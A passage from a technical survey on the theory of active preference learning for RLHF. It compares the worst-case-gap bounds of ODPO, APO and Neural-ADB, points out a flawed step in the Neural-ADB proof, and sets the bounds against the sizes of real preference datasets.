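ODPO then sends all the comparisons to labellers in one batch, fits the reward once and picks the response with the highest estimated reward on every prompt. Fully adaptive algorithms wait for each label before choosing the next comparison, which Scheid and colleagues consider unrealistic. ODPO avoids this wait, but it can't use the labels to choose further comparisons.

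They prove that the expected worst-case gap is at most

30 · (d + 2)/√T · √log((4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√T

when T is at least d². They also prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which the gap is at least d·e^(−5)/(4√T), provided that d is at least 16. The proof of the lower bound gives every feature a weight so small that T labels leave a fixed chance of getting its sign wrong. A single prompt with many responses is enough for this, so the difficulty comes from the number of features and would remain if the pool were tiny.

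Apart from a logarithm, both bounds scale as d/√T, so ODPO's rate is optimal. But even without the logarithm, the constant in the upper bound is about 18,000 times the one in the lower bound. Scheid and colleagues assume that the parameter and the feature vectors have length at most 1, so no policy can have a gap above 2. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, their upper bound falls below 2 only after more than two billion labels, while they say usual datasets have between 1,000 and 100,000. At two billion labels the lower bound is about 0.00003. The bounds therefore show how the gap scales but barely constrain its size at any realistic number of labels, and the paper contains no experiments that might narrow the range.

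The same assumption is why κ does not appear in the bound. Because lengths are at most 1, no reward difference exceeds 2, so no response beats another more than 88% of the time and 1/σ′ stays below 10. The theorem does not cover prompts on which one answer is obviously wrong, including the odd prompt, whose reward difference is 9.21.

Later work has adapted the idea to other ways of generating comparisons. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) controls the worst-case variance by computing a D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tailors its design to the problem, and the number of labels it needs depends on how hard the problem is.

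Kim and colleagues built a design for DPO, where a sampler typically draws both responses to a prompt independently from one distribution. They first compute a G-optimal design over the responses to each prompt and then a second one that decides how often to use each prompt. The largest variance factor is at most d² instead of d, and they leave open whether a better choice of prompts could reduce it to the order of d. Half of the training comparisons come from this design and half from the current model. If the rewards are bounded, two rounds and on the order of d/ε² labels are enough to reach an error of ε. However, this error is a kind of average over a fixed distribution of prompts, so the theorem doesn't bound the worst-case gap. The method also has to solve a separate design problem for every prompt in the pool.

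In control tasks, labellers compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and the learner must run policies to produce them before it can request a comparison. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore collect a batch of trajectory pairs first and then decide which ones to label. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the pair that raises the determinant most. Finding the best selection is a hard combinatorial problem, but because the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, the greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the logarithm's best possible value. The algorithm stops early if the determinant reaches the level that labelling every pair once would have given.

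For this version, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. They bound the final policy's suboptimality, at order √(κd³/T), only for a simpler version that labels every pair. That suboptimality is measured by expected performance from the task's usual starting states, which is again an average. Neither theorem shows that design reduces the number of labels needed, and they point out that in the worst case any algorithm with regret of order √T needs a number of labels proportional to T.

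Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' evidence for a saving in labels comes from a simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole and the task's built-in reward function supplies the labels. Over ten runs, the version with design needed the fewest labels and did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. The version that labels every pair used at most 150 labels, against 4.9 million reward evaluations for ordinary reinforcement learning. The version with design also performed competitively with the fewest labels in a further test of the final policies, although no theorem covers it there. The task is easy and the preferences behind the labels are perfectly consistent, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call for tests on harder tasks with human feedback.

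## APO: always querying the most uncertain comparison

Unlike ODPO, Active Preference Optimization (APO) refits the reward after every label, then queries the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. Das and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and revised it in June 2024 and June 2025. The last revision added the lower bound of order d/√T and softened a claim about the curvature constant κ.

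### One round of APO

APO assumes a linear reward with an unknown parameter θ*. The user supplies an upper bound S on the length of θ*. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Find θ̂_t, the parameter of length at most S that makes the labels so far most likely. In the first round there are no labels, and θ̂_1 is zero.
2. Compute the information matrix H_t = λI + Σ σ′(z_s·θ̂_t) z_s z_sᵀ, where the sum runs over all earlier comparisons, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number.
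3. For every prompt and every pair of responses to it, compute the uncertainty b_t(z) = √(zᵀ H_t⁻¹ z).
4. Query the comparison with the largest uncertainty and record the label.

Without the limit in the first step, the fit would have no solution when the labels all agree.

H_t resembles the matrix V(π) of optimal design, but it weights each label by the slope of σ, so a label on a pair that nearly everyone judges the same way adds little to H_t. The slopes depend on the current estimate, so APO reweights all old labels in every round. With these weights, b_t(z) is roughly the standard error of the estimated reward difference for comparison z.

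After T rounds, APO averages the estimates θ̂_1 to θ̂_T into one parameter, θ_T. For each prompt, the policy picks the response with the highest reward under θ_T. Averaging helps with the proof because the reweighting can make a comparison more uncertain than it was in an earlier round, so the last estimate is not guaranteed to be the best.

The third step searches the whole pool, so with 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, APO computes 60,000 uncertainties for every label it collects.

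### The theorem

The main result is Theorem 4.3 in the June 2024 version, which became Theorem 3 in the 2025 version. It assumes the BTL model, a linear reward, feature vectors of length at most 1 and a θ* of length at most S. Das and colleagues also require the components of θ* to sum to zero, but their proof uses only the limit on its length. They set λ = 1/(4S²(2 + 2S)²). Then for any δ between 0 and 1, the worst-case gap R(T) satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

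R(T) ≤ C · γ_T(δ) · √( S · log(1 + T/(λκd)) · κd/T ),

where γ_T(δ) = C · S · √( d log(ST/d) + log(T/δ) ).

C stands for constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Multiplied out, the leading term is

S^(3/2) · d · √(κ/T),

times logarithms.

κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(z·θ) over all comparisons in the pool and all parameters θ of length at most S. It therefore depends on the largest reward difference that the user's limit S allows, which may be much larger than the true one. Feature differences can have length 2, so reward differences can reach 2S and κ can reach about e^(2S). Raising S from 5 to 6 as a precaution can multiply √κ by about 2.7. APO never uses κ, which appears only in the guarantee.

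The rate matches the lower bound of order d/√T in its dependence on d and T, but that bound gives no information about the dependence on κ. Das and colleagues prove it using problems in which no two responses to a prompt differ in reward by more than d/√T. With a large budget, each response in a duel therefore wins with probability close to 1/2, and the curvature of σ has no effect.

### From one prompt to every prompt

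The proof starts with a single prompt. Let z be the feature difference between the best response to it and the response that the policy picks, so that the gap on this prompt is z·θ*. The policy picked its response because θ_T gave that response at least as high a reward as the best one. Hence z·θ_T is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the gap can't make the result smaller:

z·θ* ≤ z·(θ* − θ_T) = (1/T) Σ z·(θ* − θ̂_t).

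The gap is therefore at most the error in one estimated reward difference, averaged over the rounds. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the error in each round into two factors:

z·(θ* − θ̂_t) ≤ (distance from θ̂_t to θ*, measured with H_t) × b_t(z).

The first factor is the same for every prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stays below a confidence radius of C · S^(3/2) · √(d log(St/d) + log(t/δ)) in every round. Das and colleagues adapt this radius from earlier work on logistic bandits, in which a learner picks single options and sees a yes or a no. Their contribution is to measure the distance with slopes taken at the estimate instead of at the unknown θ*. They can do this because the rate of change of σ's slope is never larger than the slope itself. Using the estimate gives APO a factor of √κ, where their more general algorithm for arbitrary preference functions has κ.

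The second factor, b_t(z), still belongs to one prompt, and z depends on a policy that doesn't exist until the last round. This is where the maximum over prompts comes in. In round t, APO queried the comparison z_t with the largest uncertainty in the whole pool, so

b_t(z) ≤ b_t(z_t)

for every prompt at once. From here on, the bound contains only comparisons that APO has queried.

A learner that draws prompts at random can't take this step. In the two-feature example with one odd prompt, every comparison starts with an uncertainty of 1,431, which is large because λ is tiny. If 500 labels all fall on ordinary prompts and all favour response a, the uncertainty drops to 427 on those prompts but only to 1,257 on the odd one. Low uncertainty on the comparisons the learner has queried therefore doesn't guarantee low uncertainty on the one it missed.

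The remaining step is to show that the queried comparisons become less uncertain. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so H_t ⪰ V_t/κ, where V_t = κλI + Σ z_s z_sᵀ is the unweighted matrix. Therefore b_t(z_t) is at most √κ · u_t, where u_t = √(z_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ z_t). The factor √κ enters only at this step.

### Why the uncertainties shrink

The last step uses the elliptical potential lemma, a standard result. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) gives a short proof based on the determinant of V_t. Adding a comparison with uncertainty u_t multiplies the determinant by 1 + u_t², but T vectors of bounded length can raise it only to about (T/d)^d. The logarithms of these factors therefore add up to at most about d log T, so very few queries can have a large uncertainty.

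Suppose there are two features, every feature difference has length 1, and V_1 is the identity matrix. After 500 queries the determinant is at most 251², or 63,001. A query with an uncertainty of one half multiplies the determinant by 1.25, so at most 49 of the 500 queries can have that much uncertainty, whichever comparisons the learner chose.

In general, the squares u_t² add up to at most 2d log(1 + T/(λκd)), up to a constant inside the logarithm. The average u_t over T rounds is therefore at most √(2d log(1 + T/(λκd))/T). Multiplying this by √κ and the confidence radius gives the theorem.

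The lemma holds for any sequence of queries, including random ones. Choosing queries actively is needed only to extend the result from the queried comparisons to the whole pool.

Das and colleagues omit a condition that the lemma needs. The usual version caps each term u_t² at 1, and without that cap the inequality can fail in the first round. If S = 1, κλ is about 0.15, so a first query with a feature difference of length 2 has u_1² of about 27. With two features, their version would limit it to 10.7. The error is easy to repair, because *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) proves that the number of rounds with an uncertainty above 1 is at most of order d, times a logarithm that doesn't involve T. These rounds add a term of order 1/T to the bound on the gap, which soon becomes negligible next to 1/√T.

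The logarithm in the lemma may be unnecessary for APO. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) cites a proof that, even with one feature, the uncertainties in some sequences of queries sum to order √(T log T). But with one feature, APO would always query the longest feature difference, and the sum would grow only like 2√T.

### APO on the two-direction example

In the example, response a is better by 9.21 on every prompt, and all prompts except the odd one have the same feature difference. Let S be 18.42, the true length of θ*.

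All the feature differences have length 1, so every comparison ties for most uncertain at APO's first query. Suppose APO picks an ordinary prompt and the labeller prefers a. The fit then gives (18.42, 0), the same wrong estimate that the random learner reached. This estimate puts the reward difference on ordinary prompts at 18.42 in favour of a, where the slope of σ is about one in a hundred million, so the label barely changes H_t. The uncertainty falls from 1,431 to 1,417 on ordinary prompts and to 1,427 on the odd prompt. APO always picks the larger, even though the two differ by less than 1%, so its second query goes to the odd prompt. If the first query had gone to the odd prompt, the second would have gone to an ordinary one.

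If both labels favour a, as they almost always do, the constrained fit is θ*, as it is under the optimal design. The estimated reward differences are now 9.21, which is correct, and the slope there is about 10,000 times larger than at 18.42. The new weights cut the uncertainty on every prompt to about 100.

The exact match depends on setting S to the true length. With a larger S, the estimate would be too long, but it would point in the same direction and lead to the same choices.

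The averaging delays the correct policy slightly. With a budget of three labels, θ_T is the mean of zero, the wrong estimate and the right one, so the two responses to the odd prompt are tied. From four labels on, the policy picks response a on every prompt if the labels are typical.

This success doesn't follow from the theorem. κ is about 100 million here, because a parameter of length 18.42 could point straight along one of the feature differences. For T = 500 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 340,000 times the unspecified constant, but no policy in the example can have a gap above 9.21.

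The bound is loose partly because κ is defined by the worst parameter that S allows. At θ* itself, 1/σ′ is only about 10,000, but using that value in place of κ would still give a bound of several thousand. The larger problem is that the proof bounds the size of the estimation error, whereas a policy depends only on the sign of each reward difference, and a single label nearly always determines that sign here.

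### Is the factor √κ unavoidable?

In 2024, Das and colleagues wrote that they believed the √κ in their bound was tight, and gave a reason but no proof. In 2025, they still considered it unavoidable, but they only conjectured the matching lower bound of order d√(κ/T) and said the optimal dependence on κ was unknown.

Their reason is the scale on which the loss is measured. Suppose a learner collects T labels on one pair for which the slope of σ is 1/κ. Its standard error for the win probability is 1/√(κT), which is small when κ is large. Dividing by the slope converts this into an error in reward of √(κ/T). For a reward difference of 9.21 and 500 labels, the error is 0.00045 in probability but 4.5 in reward.

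Work on logistic bandits measures losses in probability, and there the dependence on κ has gradually disappeared. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) gives one algorithm with cumulative regret of order √κ · d√T and another whose leading term doesn't contain κ. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, reduced the regret to order d√(T/κ) in favourable cases, so strong curvature helps the learner, and proved a matching lower bound. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) extends this to feedback with more than two possible outcomes. Dividing the regret from Abeille and colleagues by T gives d/√(κT), which has the same dependence on κ as the error in probability above.

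So Das and colleagues are right that results from logistic bandits don't carry over directly. But the argument from scale shows only that large reward differences are hard to measure, and a learner may not need to measure them to find a good policy. A policy has a gap of 0.1 when it picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses, and labels on such a pair are as informative as labels can be. It has a gap of 9 only if it prefers a response that almost every labeller would reject, and a few direct comparisons would reveal that mistake. If a learner first found the close pairs and then compared them directly, κ might affect only the search and not the term that shrinks like 1/√T. This argument is heuristic, but it makes the conjecture doubtful.

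A similar belief about the average gap has already proved wrong. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied learners that generate new responses during training. In all earlier guarantees for this setting, the number of labels grew exponentially with the range of the rewards, and researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues attribute this growth to weak opponents, which waste labels just as AE-Borda's random strings do.

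The SE-POPO algorithm works in stages and draws the second response from the model trained in the previous stage, so the opponents improve along with the learner. When a response is at most one unit of reward better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 times the reward range times its shortfall in win rate. That factor grows linearly with the range instead of exponentially, and the total number of labels grows only polynomially. The result concerns an expectation over prompts, so it doesn't refute the conjecture about the worst-case gap.

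There is also evidence on the other side. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved that for some logistic bandit problems, the number of samples needed to find the best arm does depend on κ (they use the same letter for its inverse). But the learner in a logistic bandit gets feedback on one arm at a time, so it can't compare the two best arms directly, as APO can.

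### Labels on questions already settled

APO often fails to use that ability. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* objects that rules of this kind depend only on the width of a confidence interval and not on where it lies. If the interval for one reward difference runs from 1 to 9 and the interval for another from −0.5 to 1.5, APO queries the first, although the better response there is already clear. The paper's alternative divides each uncertainty by the size of the reward difference, which prioritizes close decisions.

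The weights in H_t make the problem worse. Take two prompts whose feature differences are perpendicular and equally long, with reward differences of 1 and 6. Labels on the second prompt favour the better response 99.75% of the time and carry about one eightieth as much information as labels on the first. APO tends to equalise the two uncertainties, so if its estimates are roughly right, it collects about 494 of 500 labels on the second prompt and six on the first. On the first prompt the better response wins only 73% of its duels, and a choice based on six labels is wrong about one time in eight. When that choice is wrong, the policy has a worst-case gap of 1. Moving a few dozen of the other 494 labels to the first prompt would almost certainly have prevented the error.

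For language models, Das and colleagues use a simpler version that queries comparisons in batches and measures uncertainty with an unweighted matrix like V_t. In this example, it would give each prompt 250 labels. Its choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the labels, so a developer could list them all in advance. When it queries one comparison at a time, it picks the one that raises the matrix's determinant most, so it is a greedy form of D-optimal design. Das and colleagues point out that changing the matrix does not affect their theoretical result. The same bound therefore covers a rule that gives the close decision half of the labels and one that gives it about 1%.

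## Neural-ADB: the claim for neural reward models

APO assumes that the reward is linear in the features, which rules out some simple preferences. For example, labellers may like detail in a correct answer about the South African president and dislike it in a wrong one. If detail and accuracy are separate features, no fixed weight on detail can express both preferences. Verma and colleagues designed Neural-ADB for nonlinear rewards, which it fits with a neural network. They published it at a workshop in April 2025 and revised the paper that July. Its stated bound on suboptimality shrinks faster than those of AE-Borda and APO, but the proof has an error in the step that produces the rate.

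### How Neural-ADB picks a duel

Each round has four steps.

1. Train the network on the labels so far. The loss is the negative log-likelihood under the BTL model, plus a penalty that keeps the weights near their random starting values.
2. Compute the uncertainty of the estimated reward difference for every pair of responses to every prompt. Pick the prompt with the most uncertain pair.
3. On that prompt, take the response with the highest estimated reward as the first arm.
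4. Choose the second arm by an upper confidence bound (UCB) or by Thompson sampling, and send the two arms to a labeller.

The UCB version adds a bonus proportional to each response's uncertainty relative to the first arm to that response's estimated reward, and picks the response with the highest total. The Thompson sampling version draws a random reward for each response around its estimate, with a spread set by the same uncertainty, and picks the response with the highest draw. After T labels, the policy answers every prompt with the response that the network scores highest.

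Neural-ADB takes its rules for choosing the two arms from *Neural Dueling Bandits*, an earlier paper in which Verma and colleagues sought low cumulative regret on prompts that the learner does not choose. As a result, the pair that Neural-ADB labels may differ from the pair that led it to select the prompt.

A linear model comes with a formula for its uncertainty, but a neural network does not. Neural-ADB relies on the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks. Such a network barely moves from its starting weights during training, so its output changes almost linearly with the weights. The gradient of the output at the starting weights can therefore serve as a feature vector, with one entry for every weight. With these features (divided by √m, where m is the number of units in each layer), the feature difference z and the information matrix look much as they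 do in APO:

V_t = λκI + Σ z_s z_sᵀ, b_t(z) = √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and b_t(z) is the uncertainty of a comparison.

### The claimed rate

According to Verma and colleagues, the worst-case gap of Neural-ADB is at most of order √(d̃/T). They say this improves on AE-Borda and APO by a factor of √(d̃ log T).

The number d̃ is the effective dimension, which measures how much the feature differences vary. A bound in terms of the actual number of weights would be useless, as *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) points out, because a wide network has far more weights than the learner has labels. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, the definition is

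d̃ = log det( I + H′/(λκ) ),

where H′ is the sum of z zᵀ over all pairs of responses in all T rounds. Suppose that each prompt has two responses, all feature differences have length 1 and lie in two perpendicular directions, and 250 rounds fall in each direction. If λκ = 1, then d̃ is log(251²), or about 11. It would still be 11 if the feature vectors had a billion entries.

For a linear reward and few responses per prompt, d̃ is about d log T. The claimed rate is then roughly √(d/T), which looks better than the lower bound of order d/√T that Das and colleagues and Scheid and colleagues proved. The two results can both hold because the lower bound requires prompts with very many responses, and d̃ grows with the logarithm of that number, since H′ includes every pair. With 2^d responses to a prompt, d̃ can be of order d², and the claimed rate becomes d/√T again. Part of the apparent improvement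 over APO therefore arises because the claimed bound depends on the number of responses through d̃, while APO's bound does not depend on that number.

### From the gap to the estimation error

Lemma 1 in the Neural-ADB paper bounds the worst-case gap by the largest error in any estimated reward difference. It holds for the same reason as the first step of APO's proof. Write h for the network's estimate of the reward r, a* for the best response to a prompt and â for the policy's pick. Since h(a*) − h(â) is zero or negative,

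r(a*) − r(â) ≤ [r(a*) − r(â)] − [h(a*) − h(â)].

The right-hand side is the error in one estimated reward difference. If no such error exceeds ε on any prompt, no gap exceeds ε either.

In the running example, the careful answer has a reward of 2.0 and the bare name has a reward of 1.9. If the network scores them 1.5 and 1.6, the policy picks the bare name. The gap of 0.1 is less than the error in the difference, which is 0.2, so the lemma holds. The lemma would hold for any estimate of the reward, whether or not a network produced it.

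The next ingredient is Theorem 1 of *Neural Dueling Bandits*, which controls the estimation error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the reward difference for any comparison z is at most

( κ√(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + B√(λκ) + 1 ) · b(z) + 2ε′.

B limits how complicated the reward can be. The term ε′ is the error from treating the network as a linear model, and it is of order m^(−1/6) · T^(4/3), ignoring a logarithm and constants. For ε′ to be as small as 1/T, the width m has to be of order T^14, which for 500 labels is about 6 × 10^37 units in every layer. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) reduces the requirement to T^6 for a related algorithm, or about 10^16 units, but its theorem bounds cumulative regret, not the worst-case gap.

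The bracketed expression in the error bound acts as a confidence radius and grows like √d̃. Proving a rate of √(d̃/T) therefore requires showing that b(z) falls to order 1/√T for every comparison in the pool.

### The step that fails

A natural way to bound b(z) is through μ, the smallest eigenvalue of V_T, which measures the information in the direction of feature space where the labels provide the least. The bound b(z) is at most the length of z divided by √μ, so the factor 1/√T would follow if μ grew in proportion to T.

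The proof of Theorem 1 in the Neural-ADB paper uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues replace the information from each round, Σ_s, with a maximum, using Σ_s ≤ Σ_max. Summing over the rounds gives an upper bound on V_T of about T · Σ_max. An upper bound on information implies a lower bound on uncertainty, but the theorem requires an upper bound on uncertainty.

In the two-feature example with one odd prompt, suppose that the regularisation term is 1 and all 500 labels fall on ordinary prompts. The inequality holds because each label adds at most one unit of information in any direction. If V_T were as large as the inequality allows in every direction, the uncertainty on the odd prompt would be 0.045, but it is actually 0.87. The inequality holds whichever prompts the learner labels, so it can't show that the labels cover the whole pool.

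A better argument about the smallest eigenvalue cannot repair the proof either. V_T has one row for each weight, and each label adds information in only one direction. If the network has p weights and p is larger than T, at least p − T directions receive no information. The smallest eigenvalue then stays at λκ, the value that regularisation gives it, and the resulting bound on b(z) does not shrink as the learner collects more labels. The theory requires p to be much larger than T, and even a modest network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 3,550 weights.

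Some work on linear dueling bandits assumes that the smallest eigenvalue grows fast enough. That can be reasonable for a model with a few features, but it is impossible for a network with more weights than labels. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty only in the network's last layer, which has as many weights as there are input features. A few hundred labels could give a matrix of that size full rank, but someone would still have to prove that the learner's queries do so. The method also assumes that the last layer can represent the reward.

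The published proof therefore does not establish the rate of √(d̃/T). The latest version of the paper, revised in July 2025, still contains the faulty step. The rate could be correct even though this proof fails.

### What a repaired proof could show

APO's proof does not use a smallest eigenvalue, because it sums the uncertainties of the queried comparisons. If Neural-ADB labelled the most uncertain pair in the pool, the uncertainty would fall like √(d̃/T) by the same argument. Multiplying this by the confidence radius gives a gap of order d̃/√T, which is √d̃ times the claimed rate.

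This confidence radius makes that loss unavoidable. In a linear model with d features, ignoring regularisation, no design brings the largest variance factor below d. At least one comparison therefore has an uncertainty of √(d/T) or more, and multiplying this uncertainty by the radius again gives a term of order d/√T. The improvement Verma and colleagues claim seems to come from the faulty step, which assigns every comparison an uncertainty of order 1/√T. A correct proof of the faster rate would need a smaller radius.

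Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, found one for a simpler problem, in which the learner looks for the best option in a single context. Their algorithm, MR-LPF, works in stages. In each stage, it always queries the most uncertain pair among the remaining options, and at the end it discards every option that the labels show is probably worse than another. With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, the first three stages have 100, 1,000 and 3,163.

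Within a stage, the choice of pairs depends on the earlier choices but not on their outcomes. This independence allows a tighter confidence bound, whose radius depends on the logarithm of the number of options instead of the complexity of the reward function. Kayal and colleagues prove that the best option beats the one MR-LPF selects with probability at most 1/2 + O(√(Γ/T)), up to logarithmic factors. Here Γ is the maximum information gain, which also appears in AE-Borda's theorem and matches the usual effective dimension up to logarithmic factors.

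The result also concerns APO's factor of √κ, which Das and colleagues conjectured to be unavoidable. In a single context, κ affects only the early search. It disappears from the bound once the budget is large enough, because only options close in reward remain after the first stage. For these options, the shortfall in reward is only about four times the shortfall in win rate, so the improvement holds on either scale.

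A learner that picks its own prompts could apply the same scheme to a whole pool of prompts by querying the most uncertain pair of surviving responses to any one prompt. The logarithmic term would then depend on the number of comparisons in the whole pool. Kayal and colleagues do not prove this extension, and they assume a known kernel, whereas Neural-ADB trains a network. The extension is still a plausible way to reach a worst-case rate of the form that Verma and colleagues claim.

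### A doubt about the algorithm itself

Neural-ADB selects the prompt with the most uncertain pair but then labels a different pair, and it can get stuck on that prompt. This difference from MR-LPF may matter more than the proof.

Suppose one prompt has two equally good answers and a third whose reward is lower by 2. Another prompt has two answers whose rewards differ by 0.5. The prompts share no features, so labels on one give no information about the other. The uncertainty of a pair after n comparisons is about 1/√n, and the UCB bonus is ten times the uncertainty.

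On the first prompt, Neural-ADB stops testing the poor answer after about 25 comparisons, when the bonus of 10/√25 = 2 no longer makes up for the lower reward. The uncertainty about that answer stays near 0.2. The second prompt receives another label only while its uncertainty is above 0.2, so it also gets only about 25 labels. All further labels go to the two equally good answers on the first prompt, whether the budget is 500 or 50,000. On the second prompt, the better answer wins 62% of its duels, so a majority of 25 votes favours the wrong answer about one time in ten, and the policy then has a worst-case gap of 0.5.

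In the theory, the bonus grows with √d̃, and in this example d̃ grows like log T. The second prompt would therefore get on the order of log T labels, far too few for its error to shrink like 1/√T. Thompson sampling would keep testing the poor answer, but less and less often, with a similar result. An algorithm built for low cumulative regret should behave this way.

The calculation treats the network as a linear model and the prompts as unrelated, but real prompts share features. Labels on one prompt would then reduce the uncertainty on others, which might solve the problem or only delay it. If the problem persists, Neural-ADB would have to collect labels on the uncertain pair itself, since a better proof alone would not fix it.

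### How large the effective dimension can get

Even if correct, a bound of order √(d̃/T) would barely shrink as T grows if d̃ grew almost as fast as T. *Neural Dueling Bandits* assumes that d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Widening the network does not produce this slow growth, although the Neural-ADB paper presents it as a consequence of using a wide enough network. As a network gets wider, its kernel approaches a fixed limit, and d̃ approaches the value determined by that limit and the data.

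For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, that value may be large. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) gives the best known upper bound on the information gain as order T^((d−1)/d), where d is the number of inputs. If d̃ grew that fast, √(d̃/T) would shrink only like T^(−1/(2d)). With 20 inputs, halving the bound would take 2^40 (about a trillion) times as many labels. APO's argument gives a rate of d̃/√T, which would be worse, because with more than two inputs the bound would increase with the number of labels.

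This growth rate is an upper limit over all possible data, and smoother activation functions have a lower one. Prompts and responses that vary in only a few ways would also have a much smaller d̃, but that structure is an assumption about the data. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) proves that, without such an assumption, an adversary who fixes the contexts and the reward function in advance can make the regret bounds of two standard neural bandit algorithms grow in proportion to T. Bounds that grow this fast do not guarantee that the algorithm ever improves.

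### The simulations

Verma and colleagues also tested Neural-ADB on synthetic problems with square, sine and cosine reward functions. The feature vectors had 20 dimensions, the learner chose among 10 arms, and they ran each experiment 10 times. The baselines included AE-Borda.

The UCB version had the lowest average gap and the lowest cumulative regret for the square, sine and cosine rewards. It also had the smallest worst-case gap, the measure that the theorem is about, for square and sine, but not for cosine. This exception may be partly due to the rule for choosing arms, which favours responses that already look good. But a maximum over prompts varies a lot from run to run, so with ten repetitions the cosine result could also be chance.

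The problems became harder as Verma and colleagues increased the number of dimensions or arms. They had found the same in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, where the cumulative regret of both the UCB and Thompson sampling algorithms rose as they increased either number from 5 to 25. Adding arms creates more pairs to tell apart, and the network could learn more possible reward functions when there are more dimensions.

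Simulations of this kind can show that a neural reward model is useful when the reward is not linear, but they can't replace the missing proof. The experiments in *Neural Dueling Bandits* used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, retrained it only every 20 rounds, and computed the features from the current weights instead of the initial ones. The theory covers none of these choices. The square reward was 10(x·θ)², with every component of x and θ drawn between −1 and 1. With five dimensions, this reward averages about 5.6, while the theorem assumes rewards lie between −1 and 1.

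## What a shrinking bound says about reliability

For linear rewards, the bounds for ODPO and APO shrink as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. But a developer has a fixed number of labels, and what those labels guarantee depends on the factor in front of 1/√T and on several assumptions. Some of these assumptions fail in ways that more labels can't fix.

### From a rate to a label count

If the bound shrinks at a 1/√T rate, halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 990,000 more to cut the bound to a tenth.

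The leading term of APO's bound, S^(3/2) · d · √(κ/T), gives a rough idea of the absolute numbers. With an unspecified constant of 1 and no logarithms, it falls to a value g when

T = S³ d² κ / g².

The table assumes 100 features and converts each gap g into a win rate, σ(g). If reward differences go up to 2, S is 1 and κ is about 9.5; if they go up to 5, S is 2.5 and κ is about 150.

| Bound on the worst-case gap | Best response wins at most | Labels, differences up to 2 | Labels, differences up to 5 |
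|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 95,000 | 24 million |
| 0.5 | 62% | 380,000 | 94 million |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 9.5 million | 2.4 billion |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 38 million | 9.4 billion |

The wider range of rewards raises the count about 250-fold, with a factor of roughly 16 from κ and another 16 from S. At a 5% chance of failure, restoring the logarithms raises the count from 9.5 million to about 3.2 billion.

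These figures are the label budgets at which an upper bound reaches a given value. The bound has to hold for the hardest problem its assumptions allow, so they can't be used to predict how many labels a developer needs. With 100 features, 10,000 labels and S = 1, the leading term is 3.1, although the gap can never exceed 2. On an easy problem, where every prompt has a clear winner, a finite number of labels can bring the gap to exactly zero.

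### How large preference datasets are

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe what they believe is the largest curated collection of preference data. It has 40 million pairs, of which they kept 26 million for training. Human annotators took part only in the first stage, which gathered about a million pairs, and language models labelled many of those. Language models and a reward model curated the rest.

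At 26 million labels, APO's leading term is 0.06 with 100 features and 0.46 with the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2. It is 2.5 with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, and 7.4 with the 12,288 that the survey by Liu and colleagues lists for GPT-3. These figures again assume that no gap can exceed 2, so for the two larger models the bound excludes nothing. (The comparison is only about size, since the theorem covers comparisons that APO itself has chosen.)

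Many developers use far less data. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that DPO on 5,000 selected pairs did about as well as DPO on the full set of 16,500, and that even 1,000 pairs improved the model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat the results of standard datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the ideal amount of preference data depends on the task. At 16,500 labels and 100 features, APO's leading term is still 2.4, so models improve with amounts of data at which the bound guarantees nothing.

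These findings concern average benchmark scores, not the largest shortfall on any prompt, so they do not contradict the theory. The successful selection rules also favoured pairs with a large difference in quality. Under the BTL model, labels on such pairs carry the least information about the size of the reward difference, so the theory behind the bound does not explain why they are useful for training.

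### Rewards that the model cannot represent

The label counts all assume realizability. Without it, some error remains however much data the developer collects. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the resulting loss by the largest error in any reward difference, the same step that begins the proofs for APO and Neural-ADB. Training fits the labels it has, and the error on other comparisons can be much larger. The loss would be mild if training instead found the function whose largest error is smallest.

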